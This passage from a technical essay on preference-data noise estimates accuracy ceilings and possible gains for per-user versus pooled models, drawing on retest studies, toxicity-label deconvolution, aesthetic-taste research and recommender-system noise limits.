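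*Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) studies a general form of this problem, in which each of many coins has its own unknown bias and gets only a few tosses. With $t$ tosses per coin, one can estimate the averages across coins of the first $t$ powers of the bias. In preference data, each comparison is a coin and each answer is a toss. Because the choice of which response counts as "heads" is arbitrary, the odd powers add nothing, so only even-numbered answers (the second, fourth, sixth and so on) provide new information.

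The fourth answer distinguishes the two users from the earlier example. Both repeat 80% of their answers, but one flips 11% of the time on every comparison, while the other guesses on 40% of comparisons.

| Four answers to a comparison | Flips 11% of the time | Certain or guessing |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 62% | 65% |
| Three to one | 32% | 20% |
| Two to two | 6% | 15% |

A third retest hardly helps if only the unanimous comparisons are considered. Telling 62% from 65% takes about a thousand comparisons, and even then the difference is only about two standard errors. The share of comparisons with two answers on each side is much more informative, and would distinguish these two users four times in five with about 70 independent comparisons.

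Real raters are probably somewhere in between, and finding where takes more data. Let $T$ be the share of comparisons whose four answers split three to one. The average fourth power of the margin is $1-2T$, just as the average square is $2S-1$. Suppose $S$ is 80% and $T$ is 26%, halfway between its values in the table. The lowest ceiling consistent with both figures is 84%, for a rater who guesses on a quarter of comparisons and has a constant margin of 0.89 on the rest. The highest is 87%, for a rater who is certain on 43% of comparisons and has a constant margin of 0.55 on the rest.

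This range is much narrower than the original 80–89%, but it assumes exact values of $S$ and $T$. With 460 comparisons, the margin of error for $T$ would be about four points, which would widen the range to 81–88% even if $S$ were known exactly. That is a small improvement for 1,840 judgments, and raters are more likely to remember a comparison they see four times. A third retest is useful for ruling out extreme patterns of noise but inefficient for estimating the ceiling precisely.

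Assuming a shape for the spread of choice probabilities gives a single figure more cheaply, as in the earlier example of an even spread, which has 67% self-agreement and a 75% ceiling. The symmetric beta distribution extends this to other rates. It has one parameter, $a$, which is 1 for an even spread. Smaller values push the probabilities towards 0 and 1, and larger values gather them around one half. Fitting it to a self-agreement rate gives

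$$a = \frac{1-S}{2S-1}, \qquad C = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{a\,4^{a}\,B(a,a)},$$

where $B$ is the beta function. At 68% self-agreement the ceiling is 76%, and at 80% it is 86%.

These figures are reasonable central estimates, but two answers per comparison can't confirm the assumed shape of the curve. Four answers per comparison would test it, because at 80% self-agreement the fitted curve predicts three-to-one splits on about 25% of comparisons.

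It is also possible to fit the spread without assuming its shape. If a rater gives $t$ answers to each of $N$ comparisons and picks the first response $X_i$ times on comparison $i$, the maximum likelihood estimate is the distribution $Q$ that maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \int_0^1 \binom{t}{X_i}\, y^{X_i}(1-y)^{t-X_i}\, dQ(y).$$

*Sharper Bounds for Chebyshev Moment Matching, with Applications* (2024) contrasts this with the simpler method of using each coin's observed share of heads as its bias. With $t$ answers to each of $N$ comparisons, that method's error is of order $1/\sqrt{t} + 1/\sqrt{N}$, so it remains large when $t = 2$, however many comparisons there are. Maximum likelihood does better when there are enough answers, but with only two per comparison, many distributions fit equally well, and there is no reason to prefer the one a program returns.

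*Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (2019) also describes a method that sorts the coins into groups using the first half of their tosses and measures each group using the second half. Because the tosses are separate, the luck that put a coin in a group doesn't bias that group's result. Researchers could measure self-agreement separately for strong and weak preferences in the same way, with one session to sort the comparisons and two later sessions to measure agreement.

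### The disagreement deconvolution

Gordon and colleagues used repeated labels to rescore existing classifiers with a method they called the disagreement deconvolution. Developers usually test a toxicity classifier against the majority label for each comment, which hides the people who disagree. The disagreement deconvolution estimates how many people would agree with the classifier if each person gave their primary label.

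They applied it to the Jigsaw data, which has 1.8 million comments, each labelled by four to ten annotators, and includes 100,696 repeated labels. Few annotators labelled a comment more than twice, so they couldn't calculate a flip rate for each person and comment. Instead, they sorted the comments into 20 bands by how the annotators' votes had split, and assumed that comments in the same band had similar flip rates. The 29.1% self-disagreement rate mentioned earlier came from the band where 55–60% of annotators had chosen one label, and implies a flip rate of 17.6%.

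The bands also make the estimate more accurate. Suppose half the comments have a self-disagreement rate of 10% and the other half a rate of 40%. Averaging the flip rates calculated for each half gives 16.5%, while using the overall self-disagreement rate of 25% gives only 14.6%. Even 16.5% is a minimum, because flip rates may vary within each half. Sorting by other people's disagreement is also safer than sorting by the strength of a rater's own first answer, which directly affects whether the second answer matches.

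The next step is to estimate how many annotators would give each primary label. Let $v$ be the observed share of votes for "toxic", $q$ the share of annotators whose primary label is "toxic", and $f$ the flip rate. The same reasoning that corrects a model's accuracy for flips gives

$$q = \frac{v-f}{1-2f}.$$

If the result is negative, the method sets it to zero.

In the paper's example, six of ten annotators call a comment toxic and the flip rate is 17.6%. The formula gives $(0.6-0.176)/(1-0.352) = 0.65$ for "toxic" and 0.35 for "non-toxic". The paper prints 0.54 and 0.28 and describes the remaining 18% as labels that aren't primary. These figures are 0.65 and 0.35 multiplied by $1-f$, so the paper seems to remove the flipped labels twice. This doesn't change the proportions in the final test set, because the method discards the 18%, and 0.54 to 0.28 is the same ratio as 0.65 to 0.35.

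Finally, the researchers drew ten labels for each comment from the estimated primary labels and scored the classifier against them using ROC AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one. A well-known type of Jigsaw classifier scored 0.973 against majority labels and 0.726 against the estimated primary labels. An "oracle" that always gives the majority label scored 1.0 against majority labels and 0.734 against the estimated primary labels.

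The oracle's score against the raw individual labels was 0.697, so removing the estimated noise raised it by less than 0.04. Stable disagreement between annotators therefore caused most of the oracle's errors, and a pooled model can't predict that disagreement but a per-user model might. This conclusion depends on the flip rates, which could be too low. Crowdsourcing projects often repeat questions as attention checks, and if the Jigsaw repeats came soon after the first labels, annotators may have remembered their answers.

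To validate the method, the researchers used the 2,662 cases, spread over 577 comments, in which an annotator had labelled a comment at least three times, and took the annotator's most common answer as the primary label. The deconvolution, working from a single label per annotator, moved the oracle's accuracy only 27.4% of the way towards its accuracy on these primary labels, and its ROC AUC only 35.5% of the way. The primary labels were also imperfect, because with a flip rate of 11%, the most common of three answers would be wrong about 3.5% of the time.

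*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) shows how rescoring can fail if a classifier's errors are related to the raters' flips. Suppose 90% of labels are correct and a classifier matches 90% of them. The classifier could be right every time, or only 80% of the time if it repeats every label error and makes as many of its own. Estimating a ceiling and comparing it with the unadjusted accuracy avoids this problem.

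### Estimating flips without repeated labels

Many datasets contain no repeats, so Gordon and colleagues also offer an estimate based on matrix factorization, which recommender systems use to predict one person's ratings from those of similar people. A perfect per-annotator model would have an error rate equal to the flip rate, so they use the error rate of the best available model as their estimate.

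Inferring the flip rate from a model's errors is circular if the aim is to measure how much a per-user model could still improve. A weak model makes many errors, which leads to a high estimated flip rate and a low ceiling, so the model seems close to its limit. For Jigsaw, the factorization model's error rate on held-out labels implied a flip rate of 22.2%, compared with 12.2% from the repeats.

The researchers therefore used the model's error rate on its training labels, 16.3%, because it was lower and closer to the retest figure. But training error depends on the model's flexibility as well as on the annotators. A model with enough parameters could memorise every label, giving an estimated flip rate of zero and a ceiling of 100%. Tuning the model on held-out data limits its flexibility but doesn't make the training error equal the flip rate.

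The two approaches differed even more on another of their datasets, in which people rated web pages for adult content. Factorization gave a flip rate of 22.6%, while 5,840 repeated labels gave 5.4%. If these rates limit a per-user model, its accuracy ceiling would be about 77% by the first estimate and about 95% by the second. A small retest would support an estimate of the ceiling better than a large set of single labels.

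### Ceilings based on other raters

A common substitute for a retest is to see how well the other raters predict each rater's judgments. Golan and colleagues had 30 people judge how likely each digit was to be present in each of 820 images. They correlated each person's judgments with the average of the other 29 and used the mean correlation as a lower bound on the best possible score. For an upper bound, they calculated the highest average correlation that any single set of predictions could have with the 30 people's judgments.

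Both bounds apply only to models that make the same prediction for everyone, so lasting differences between raters lower the bounds just as random errors do, even if each rater is perfectly consistent.

The table shows two groups of raters who would, on average, choose A equally often if each person judged a comparison once. In one group, 60% of raters prefer A, 40% prefer B, and everyone chooses against their own preference 10% of the time. In the other, every rater picks A 58% of the time.

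| | Stable differences | Shared near-indifference |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for A | 58% | 58% |
| Between-rater agreement | 51% | 51% |
| Ceiling for a pooled model | 58% | 58% |
| Self-agreement | 82% | 51% |
| Ceiling for a per-user model | 90% | 58% |

Predicting each rater from the others would give the same accuracy for both groups, at most about 58%. This is a correct limit for a pooled model but only a lower bound on the ceiling for a per-user model. A per-user model that scored 75% on the first group would have exceeded 58% by learning something about individuals.

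Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of ceiling in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*. They had groups of 12 people rank pairs of faces by how different the two faces looked. They describe their noise ceiling as the best possible performance given the variation within and between people. This ceiling suits the neural networks they tested, which make one prediction for everybody, but a network fitted to one participant could exceed it.

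Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, asked people how strongly they associated phrases such as "a defined jawline" with women, men or non-binary people. They correlated each rater's scores with the average of the other raters' scores, and calculated the highest correlation a model could have with the average rating. They treat both as ceilings, but the first measures how well a typical rater matches the group, which a good pooled model could exceed. Neither figure measures how predictable one person's ratings are, because no participant rated the same phrase twice.

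Psychologists developed generalizability theory to analyse the reliability of tests, and it can also describe what a retest adds. It divides the variance in scores by source, which Stanford AIMS Lab's chapter lists as the person, the item, the interaction between them (a person's unusual response to a particular item) and a residual. For preference labels, the item is the comparison, the interaction is a rater's personal taste, and the residual is variation from one occasion to the next. If the order of the responses is random, no rater favours the first response on average, so the variance due to the person disappears.

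The remaining parts follow from the two kinds of agreement. Writing $I$ for between-rater agreement, the shares of the variance are

$$\underbrace{2I-1}_{\text{comparison}}, \qquad \underbrace{2(S-I)}_{\text{personal taste}}, \qquad \underbrace{2(1-S)}_{\text{occasion}}.$$

In the group with stable differences, the shares are 3% for the comparison, 61% for taste and 36% for noise. In the group with shared near-indifference, they are 3%, 0% and 97%. With only one answer from each rater, researchers can estimate the comparison's share but not how the other 97% divides between taste and noise. Recruiting more raters makes the 3% estimate more precise but doesn't help separate taste from noise.

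## How large a per-user gain can be

A per-user model can beat the best pooled model only where people's preferences differ in a lasting way. The pooled ceiling is the highest expected accuracy a model can reach when it must give every user the same answer, and the per-user ceiling is the highest it can reach when its answer can depend on the user. The difference between the two ceilings is the largest expected gain a per-user model can show over the best pooled model on the same labels.

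### One answer for everyone, or one for each user

Barreto and colleagues explain the difference with a game. A player picks one of two responses, then a user drawn at random from the population chooses between them. The player wins if the two choices match. The best strategy is to pick the response with the higher average choice probability. In a second version, the player learns who the user is before picking, and can pick that user's favourite.

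Let $p$ be the chance that a randomly drawn user picks response A, and $\bar p$ its average over users. The player's chance of winning is $\max(\bar p, 1-\bar p)$ in the first version and the average of $\max(p, 1-p)$ in the second. Barreto and colleagues state the relation as

$$E\big[\max(p,\,1-p)\big] \;\ge\; \max(\bar p,\,1-\bar p).$$

The left side is the per-user ceiling for one comparison, and the right side is the pooled ceiling. For the same overall vote, the gap between them can be large if users have stable but different preferences, or zero if they all share the same near-indifference, as in the earlier example.

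The whole gain comes from users who lean against the pooled answer, because the per-user and pooled models make the same prediction for everyone else. Suppose the pooled answer is A and a user picks B 70% of the time. Predicting B for that user is right 70% of the time and predicting A is right 30% of the time, so the per-user model gains 40 points. If 30% of users are like this, the gain across all users is 12 points.

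The pooled answer isn't always the one that most users prefer. If 60% of users pick A 55% of the time and the other 40% pick B 95% of the time, A is chosen only 35% of the time overall. A pooled model should predict B, although most users lean towards A. Predicting per user gains just 6 points, because the users it helps are nearly indifferent between A and B.

### Comparing self-agreement with between-rater agreement

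Two agreement rates measure how much users' choice probabilities differ. On one comparison, a user's two answers match with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which averages over users to

$$S = 1 - 2\bar p + 2E[p^2].$$

Two different users, drawn independently, match with probability

$$I = \bar p^2 + (1-\bar p)^2 = 1 - 2\bar p + 2\bar p^2.$$

Subtracting gives

$$S - I = 2\big(E[p^2] - \bar p^2\big) = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p).$$

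Averaged over comparisons, the gap between self-agreement and between-rater agreement is twice the variance between raters in choice probability. A variance can't be negative, so people agree with themselves at least as often as with each other. If the two rates are equal, the variance is zero and all users have the same choice probabilities on every comparison. Personalization then can't improve accuracy, even if both rates are low.

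The same gap also limits the gain from above. Since $\max(p, 1-p) = \tfrac12 + |p - \tfrac12|$, the gain on one comparison is

$$E\big|p-\tfrac12\big| - \delta, \qquad \delta = \big|\bar p - \tfrac12\big|.$$

The average distance of $p$ from one half can't exceed its root mean square, $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(p) + \delta^2}$, which is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(p)} + \delta$. The gain on one comparison is therefore at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(p)}$. Averaging over comparisons gives

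$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{S-I}{2}}.$$

A second bound comes from the limits on each ceiling. The per-user ceiling is at most $(1+\sqrt{2S-1})/2$, as derived earlier, and the same argument that puts a rater's ceiling at or above $S$ puts the pooled ceiling at or above $I$. So

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2S-1}}{2} - I.$$

The first bound is tighter when the two agreement rates are close, and the second when they are far apart. A third formula is never looser than either. Because $\delta$ and $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(p)+\delta^2}$ can't exceed one half, the gain on a comparison is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(p)(1-4\delta^2)}$. The average of $1-4\delta^2$ is $2(1-I)$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

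$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sqrt{(S-I)(1-I)}.$$

Some populations reach this limit exactly. In these populations, on some comparisons everyone always gives the same answer, and on the rest users split into two equal-sized groups with opposite, equally strong preferences.

The gain is also at least $S - (1+\sqrt{2I-1})/2$ whenever that difference is positive, because the per-user ceiling is at least $S$ and the pooled ceiling is at most $(1+\sqrt{2I-1})/2$. The table gives the resulting range.

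| Self-agreement ($S$) | Between-rater agreement ($I$) | Smallest possible gain | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 0.65 | 0 points | 10 points |
| 0.68 | 0.60 | 0 points | 18 points |
| 0.68 | 0.55 | 2 points | 24 points |
| 0.82 | 0.80 | 0 points | 6 points |
| 0.82 | 0.66 | 4 points | 23 points |
| 0.82 | 0.55 | 16 points | 35 points |

A small gap between the rates can allow a much larger per-user gain. In the first row, everyone might agree on 30% of comparisons and split into two camps on the other 70%, with members of each camp picking their camp's favourite 65% of the time. Two people from opposite camps would then agree almost as often as two people from the same camp, but knowing a person's camp would raise accuracy by 15 points on the comparisons that split them.

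Because of this sensitivity, small measurement errors can greatly change the estimated limit. If between-rater agreement $I$ is known to be 60% and a retest puts self-agreement $S$ at 68% with a margin of error of seven points, the largest possible gain is anywhere between 6 and 24 points. Memory is a worse problem, because raters who remember their earlier answers agree more with themselves but not with each other. In the earlier example, memory raised measured self-agreement from 68% to 76%. If between-rater agreement is also 68%, no gain is possible, but the formula allows up to 16 points when given the measured 76%. A shared habit of picking the left response would also look like personal taste if the retest kept the responses in the same order while between-rater agreement was measured with shuffled orders.

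Both rates also have to come from the same comparisons. That is difficult with a dataset like PRISM, in which people judge responses in their own conversations and nobody else sees the same ones. Asking strangers to judge those responses would give a between-rater rate, but strangers may want something different from the person who wrote the prompt. It can also be possible to infer something about the writer from the prompt. If questions about a child's homework come mostly from parents, a pooled model can learn what parents like, and a per-user model can improve on it only by learning how parents differ from one another.

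### Two groups that disagree half the time

Suppose a population has two equal groups. On half the comparisons, one group picks A 90% of the time and the other picks B 90% of the time. On the remaining half, both groups pick the same response 90% of the time.

Every user matches their own earlier answer with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$ on every comparison, so $S = 0.82$. On comparisons where the groups agree, two different users also match 82% of the time. Where the groups are opposed, two users from the same group still match 82% of the time, but two from different groups match $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 18\%$ of the time, for an average of 50%. Overall, $I = (0.82 + 0.50)/2 = 0.66$.

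The variance in choice probability is $0.4^2 = 0.16$ on the opposed comparisons and zero on the others, which averages to 0.08. Twice that average is 0.16, the difference between 0.82 and 0.66.

A pooled model can be right 90% of the time where the groups agree, but only 50% of the time where they are opposed. If the two cases are equally common, its ceiling is 70%. A per-user model given each user's group can be right 90% of the time in both cases, so the largest gain is 20 percentage points.

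From the two agreement rates alone, the first bound gives an upper limit of $\sqrt{0.16/2} = 28$ points, the second gives $0.90 - 0.66 = 24$ points, and the combined formula gives 23. The minimum gain is 4 points, so the two rates prove that some gain is possible in this population, but they leave its size uncertain by a factor of about six.

### Same favourite, different strength

Self-agreement can exceed between-rater agreement even when a per-user model cannot improve accuracy. Suppose half the users pick A 60% of the time and the other half pick it 95% of the time. A is the best prediction for every user, so a pooled model that always predicts A and a perfect per-user model are both right 77.5% of the time, the average of the two rates.

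Self-agreement is 71% and between-rater agreement is 65%, which would allow a gain of up to 15 points. But the users differ in a lasting way only in how strongly they favour the same response.

If all users lean the same way on every comparison, each user chooses the favourite with a probability between 50% and 100%. The variance of these probabilities is at most 1/16, so the gap between the two agreement rates, which is twice the variance, is at most 12.5 points. A larger gap guarantees that some users prefer different responses. If the gap is smaller, the two rates alone can't rule out a per-user gain of zero.

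A score that uses predicted probabilities would show the difference. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of A and the label, written as 1 for A and 0 for B, so lower is better. The best pooled model predicts 77.5% for everyone and has an expected Brier score of 0.174. The best per-user model predicts 60% for one half of users and 95% for the other half, and its expected score is 0.144. The log score, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual label, also improves, from 0.533 to 0.436.

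The Brier score has another advantage, which is that the two agreement rates determine its limits exactly. The lowest expected score for a single user and comparison is $p(1-p)$, and averaging gives

$$\text{best pooled score} = \frac{1-I}{2}, \qquad \text{best per-user score} = \frac{1-S}{2}.$$

The largest possible improvement is $(S-I)/2$, whatever the pattern of preferences. In the example with two groups, the best score falls from 0.17 to 0.09. Researchers who have one retest and several raters per comparison can calculate exactly how much a per-user model could improve its probabilities, but they can only give a range for its accuracy.

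That improvement is useful only for some applications. It doesn't help a chatbot choose between two drafts, since both kinds of user should see the same one, but it can help a chatbot decide when to offer a second draft, which it would do better to offer to the 60% users. Barreto and colleagues train their models with a log score, which rewards learning such differences, but they report accuracy, which doesn't.

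### How label noise shrinks a gain

Noise in the test labels also shrinks the measured gap between two models. If the true gain is the difference in how often they predict users' primary labels, the earlier formula for accuracy against noisy labels gives, for a constant flip rate $e$,

$$\text{measured gain} = (1-2e) \times \text{true gain}.$$

With a flip rate of 20%, which corresponds to 68% self-agreement, a true gain of ten points is measured as six. With a flip rate of 10% it is measured as eight, and with 30% as four. In the example with two groups, noise-free labels would give a pooled ceiling of 75% and a per-user ceiling of 100%, a gain of 25 points. The 10% flip rate in that example reduces the gain to the 20 points calculated above.

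A smaller gain also takes more data to detect. Suppose a per-user model and a pooled model make different predictions on 20% of comparisons, and the per-user model matches the primary label on 15% of all comparisons and the pooled model on the other 5%. With noise-free labels, a test would need about 150 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of finding the difference significant. With a flip rate of 20%, the shares become 13% and 7%, and the test would need about 430 comparisons.

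The shrinkage is worse if flips are more common on the comparisons where personalization helps. Suppose the per-user model improves true accuracy by 20 points on the contested half of comparisons and not at all on the rest, a true gain of 10 points overall. If the flip rate is 30% on the contested half and 10% on the other, the measured gain is $0.5 \times 0.4 \times 20 = 4$ points. Using the average flip rate of 20% would give 6 points. Correcting the measured gain with that average would give 6.7 points, a third less than the true gain.

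### Shared and private taste in judgments of beauty

Psychologists who study attractiveness have separated lasting personal taste from noise by asking people to rate the same images twice. Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More*, argued that earlier work had wrongly concluded that people largely share a standard of facial beauty. That work relied on Cronbach's alpha, which measures how reliable a group's average rating is. Alpha rises with the number of judges, and it reaches 0.90 for 80 judges whose ratings correlate with each other at only 0.10.

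The correlation between two individual judges, typically between 0.3 and 0.5, doesn't answer the question either. Hönekopp imagines an experiment in which judges' ratings correlate at 0.40 both with each other's and with their own earlier ratings. All the lasting variation would then be shared, and the low correlations would come entirely from noise. This is the $S = I$ case, expressed in ratings.

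In his first experiment, about 30 people rated 77 photographs of faces from 1 to 7, then again a week later in a new order. Ratings correlated at 0.40 between judges and at 0.74 between the same judge's two sessions. He used generalizability theory to divide the variance into shared taste (differences between faces in their average rating), private taste (a judge's repeatable departures from those averages) and error. The last column gives private taste as a share of private plus shared taste, leaving out differences in how generously judges rate overall.

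| Images | Shared taste | Private taste | Judge's generosity | Error | Private share of taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hönekopp, white faces | 34.0% | 32.7% | 12.6% | 18.2% | 49% |
| Hönekopp, Asian, Black and white faces | 26.3% | 33.3% | 15.2% | 21.9% | 56% |
| Hönekopp, faces of students | 32.9% | 25.8% | 18.5% | 19.2% | 44% |
| Leder and colleagues, male faces | 44.7% | 25.7% | 9.9% | 18.2% | 36% |
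| Leder and colleagues, abstract art | 15.9% | 46.5% | 13.2% | 22.6% | 74% |

The rows don't quite add up to 100% because they leave out small differences between sessions. Hönekopp concluded that private and shared taste matter about equally for faces. If generosity counts as private taste, the private share in his experiments rises to between 57% and 65%. Generosity shouldn't count when predicting choices, since a generous judge raises the score of both options.

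The last two rows come from *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016), which used the same method with 95 women, 100 faces and 100 abstract paintings. Private taste was much stronger for paintings than for faces, although participants rated the paintings slightly less consistently (a retest correlation of 0.71, compared with 0.80 for faces).

These correlations would imply accuracy ceilings if researchers paired the images and labelled each pair by which image a judge had rated higher. If the ratings are roughly normal, two scores that correlate at $r$ order a pair the same way with probability $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(r)/\pi$. A perfect pooled model's scores correlate with one judge's ratings at the square root of the between-judge correlation, and a perfect per-user model's scores do so at the square root of the retest correlation.

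| | Correlation between judges | Retest correlation | Pooled ceiling | Per-user ceiling | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (Hönekopp's first experiment) | 0.40 | 0.74 | 72% | 83% | 11 points |
| Abstract art (Leder and colleagues) | 0.20 | 0.71 | 65% | 82% | 17 points |

So even where private taste is as strong as shared taste, or nearly three times as strong, a perfect per-user model would beat a perfect pooled one by only 11 to 17 points. These figures are rough, because seven-point ratings produce many ties and aren't exactly normally distributed.

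Other studies of beauty also find that personal taste accounts for much of the variation in ratings. *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment* calls it a common finding that individual differences explain at least half the variance in aesthetic judgments. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, shared taste explained 19% of the variance in ratings of a large and varied image set, repeatable personal taste explained 59%, and the remaining 22% did not repeat. A model of the average rating could correlate with one person's ratings at no more than $\sqrt{0.19} = 0.44$, while a perfect per-user model could reach $\sqrt{0.78} = 0.88$.

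In *Beauty and the beholder*, Vessel and Rubin (2010) asked people which of two images they preferred. This is probably the experiment closest to a choice between two AI responses. People were consistent with themselves but agreed little with each other, especially about abstract images. They agreed more about real-world scenes. According to *Taxonomy of Individual Variations in Aesthetic Responses to Fractal Patterns*, Vessel and Rubin explain this by the associations that most people share with familiar things.

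### The choice of items and questions

The private share depends on which faces people rate. Hönekopp split each set of faces into those with middling average ratings and those with very high or very low ones. The private share was 84% for the middling faces and 35% for the extreme ones. The variance from private taste was about the same in both groups (0.64 and 0.68), but the variance from shared taste rose from 0.13 to 1.26, because people readily agree that a very attractive face is more attractive than a very unattractive one.

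Comparisons between AI responses should behave the same way. If one response is plainly wrong, most users will reject it and a pooled model will predict their choices well. If both are good, shared preferences matter less, and the same personal differences affect the choice more. A test set of close comparisons therefore leaves more room for a per-user gain than a random sample of real conversations.

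Barreto and colleagues selected comparisons in this way for one of their experiments. They used publicly available reward models as stand-ins for users, eight on one dataset and ten on another, and removed every example on which two or fewer disagreed with the majority. With eight stand-ins, a single answer could then match at most five of them on any remaining comparison, so a pooled model could be at most 62.5% accurate, whereas a per-user model could in principle match all eight. The filter makes sense for testing whether a method can learn differences at all, but the resulting gain would overestimate the gain in ordinary use. For studies of faces, Hönekopp advised using a sample with the range of attractiveness that people actually meet, including the extremes but not limited to them.

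The question raters are asked also affects how much private taste their ratings show. When Leder and colleagues told half their participants to rate the images as other people would, the private share fell from 74% to 68% for paintings and from 36% to 27% for faces. Guidelines that ask raters which response is better for a typical user may similarly hide some of the taste that a per-user model needs to learn.

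Individual taste matters less in simple judgments. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people's ratings of the gender of unfamiliar faces correlated at 0.87 with their own repeat ratings and 0.79 with other people's, so nearly all the stable variation was shared. For dominance, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.37. *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* similarly reports that shared taste was stronger for masculinity, while individual differences were stronger for trustworthiness. It also reports more shared variance when people had to answer yes or no. Preference data consists mostly of forced choices, so rating-scale studies may overestimate how much of its variance is individual.

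### Repeatable taste that a model can't learn

Both ceilings assume a model that has the exact probability of every choice. A real per-user model must infer a user's preferences from other comparisons, and some repeatable preferences have no connection to the rest. For example, someone may dislike a face in both sessions because it resembles a former boss. This counts as private taste in a retest, but the person's other ratings would not reveal it. The gain a model can achieve is therefore smaller than the gap between the ceilings, even with unlimited labels on other comparisons.

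Limited data reduces the gain further. Barreto and colleagues tested their model on 500 simulated users who had never contributed training labels, giving it ten comparisons from each. It predicted about 70% of their choices. Those choices contained no noise, so the per-user ceiling was 100%. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given each user's same ten comparisons in their prompts, did no better than chance.

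A per-user model can also do worse than a pooled one, since it has more to learn. Barreto and colleagues derive an upper bound on how far a trained model's error can exceed that of the best model of its kind. When all users have the same preferences, letting the model distinguish between them can't lower this bound and will usually raise it, so the model may need more training examples to do equally well. With a fixed number of raters, the bound stays above zero no matter how many labels each one gives, because a few people can't represent a whole population. For a fixed number of labels, the bound is lowest when each label comes from a different rater.

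One label per person is too little to measure self-agreement or to adapt a model to that person. A study that trains a per-user model, tests it and estimates the largest possible gain needs many raters, enough labels from some of them to learn their preferences, and a subset of comparisons that several people judge and some of those people judge twice.

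## Reported per-user results compared with the limit

Few studies meet all of these requirements, but several report enough to compare a model's score with the limit. Recommender systems researchers have been making such comparisons the longest, and a study of simulated survey respondents has the best data.

### The magic barrier on film ratings

A recommender system that predicts how many stars a particular user will give a film is a per-user model. Researchers often measure its error as the root mean square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared difference between the ratings and the predictions.

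Jasberg and Sizov (2017), in *The Magic Barrier Revisited*, trace the idea of a limit to an early experiment in which users rated the same films differently at different times. The experimenters concluded that nobody would ever predict ratings perfectly. Later researchers named the limit the "magic barrier", and the first formula for it was

$$\text{barrier} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma_i^2},$$

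where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of one user's ratings of one film over many occasions. A perfect system predicts the user's average rating for each film, so its only remaining error is the user's own variation around that average.

Researchers can estimate this barrier from one retest. Two independent ratings of the same film have an average squared difference of $2\sigma^2$, so halving that average and taking the square root gives the barrier. If users change half their ratings by one star and repeat the rest, the average squared difference is 0.5 and the barrier is $\sqrt{0.25} = 0.5$ stars. Unlike the accuracy ceiling, the barrier does not depend on how the noise is spread across films.

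In this example, a system that copied each user's earlier rating would have an error of $\sqrt{0.5} = 0.71$ stars, well above the barrier, because the earlier rating is also noisy.

The best prediction depends on the measure of error. Suppose a user gives a film one star 30% of the time, three stars 25% of the time and five stars 45% of the time. Predicting the average, 3.3 stars, gives the lowest RMSE. Predicting the median, three stars, gives the lowest average absolute error, and predicting five stars is most often exactly right. A barrier for one measure therefore does not directly apply to another.

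Jasberg and Sizov asked users to rate film trailers several times. 35% of the users always gave the same ratings, about half used two different answers, and 15% used three or more. The researchers then calculated the RMSE of three recommender systems for each round of ratings, including a perfect system that predicts each user's average. The ranking changed from round to round, and in one of the three rankings the researchers list, an imperfect system beat the perfect one.

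They concluded that the barrier is a distribution rather than a single number, since each round of ratings is one draw from what users might have answered. If the ratings vary normally, the barrier has the average value given by the formula above and a variance of approximately

$$\frac{1}{2N}\,\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}.$$

When every rating is equally noisy, the standard deviation of the barrier is $\sigma/\sqrt{2N}$. This is about 7% of the barrier for 100 ratings, 2% for 1,000, and 0.04% for the 2.8 million ratings in the test set of the Netflix Prize, a public contest to improve film recommendations. The uncertainty is negligible for a huge test set but large for a single user. The formula also assumes that each $\sigma_i$ is known, but in practice researchers estimate it from a few repeated ratings, which adds uncertainty.

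Jasberg and Sizov argue that developers should ask how likely it is that noise explains a system's score, rather than whether the system has reached the barrier. This is sensible for judging one system, but it can exaggerate the doubt about which of two systems is better. Suppose ratings vary with a standard deviation of one star, one system predicts every user's true average, and another always predicts 0.2 stars too high. On 1,000 ratings, their expected errors are 1.00 and 1.02, each with a standard deviation of about 0.02, so the two distributions overlap heavily. The better system would still have the lower error about 99.9% of the time, because an unusual rating tends to raise both systems' errors equally. That falls to 84% with 100 ratings. Comparisons of per-user and pooled models should therefore use the same labels.

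Other researchers try to remove noisy ratings. *Understand your Users* (Hawat, Al Jurdi and colleagues, 2025) reviews dozens of methods, some of which flag a rating as noise when it doesn't fit the user's habits or the item's reputation. For example, such a method might flag a generous user's low rating of an action film that most people like, but that user may simply dislike the film and would rate it low again. Hawat and colleagues acknowledge that filters can also confuse noise with a user's surprising discoveries. Filtering test labels this way would raise most models' scores by removing the ratings that are hardest to predict, and it would remove some of the individual taste that a per-user model is meant to learn.

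### Simulating 1,052 survey respondents

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model can answer questions as a particular person would. An AI interviewed each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours, covering their life story, work, health, finances and politics. The participants then completed several tests, including the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances. Two weeks later, they took the same tests again.

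The 2026 revision of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 to simulate each participant. The model received basic demographic facts, a short self-description, the interview transcript, the participant's other survey answers, or both the transcript and the survey answers. The researchers withheld the answer to each question the model had to predict. They also compared every survey question with every interview question (54,694 pairs) and removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview.

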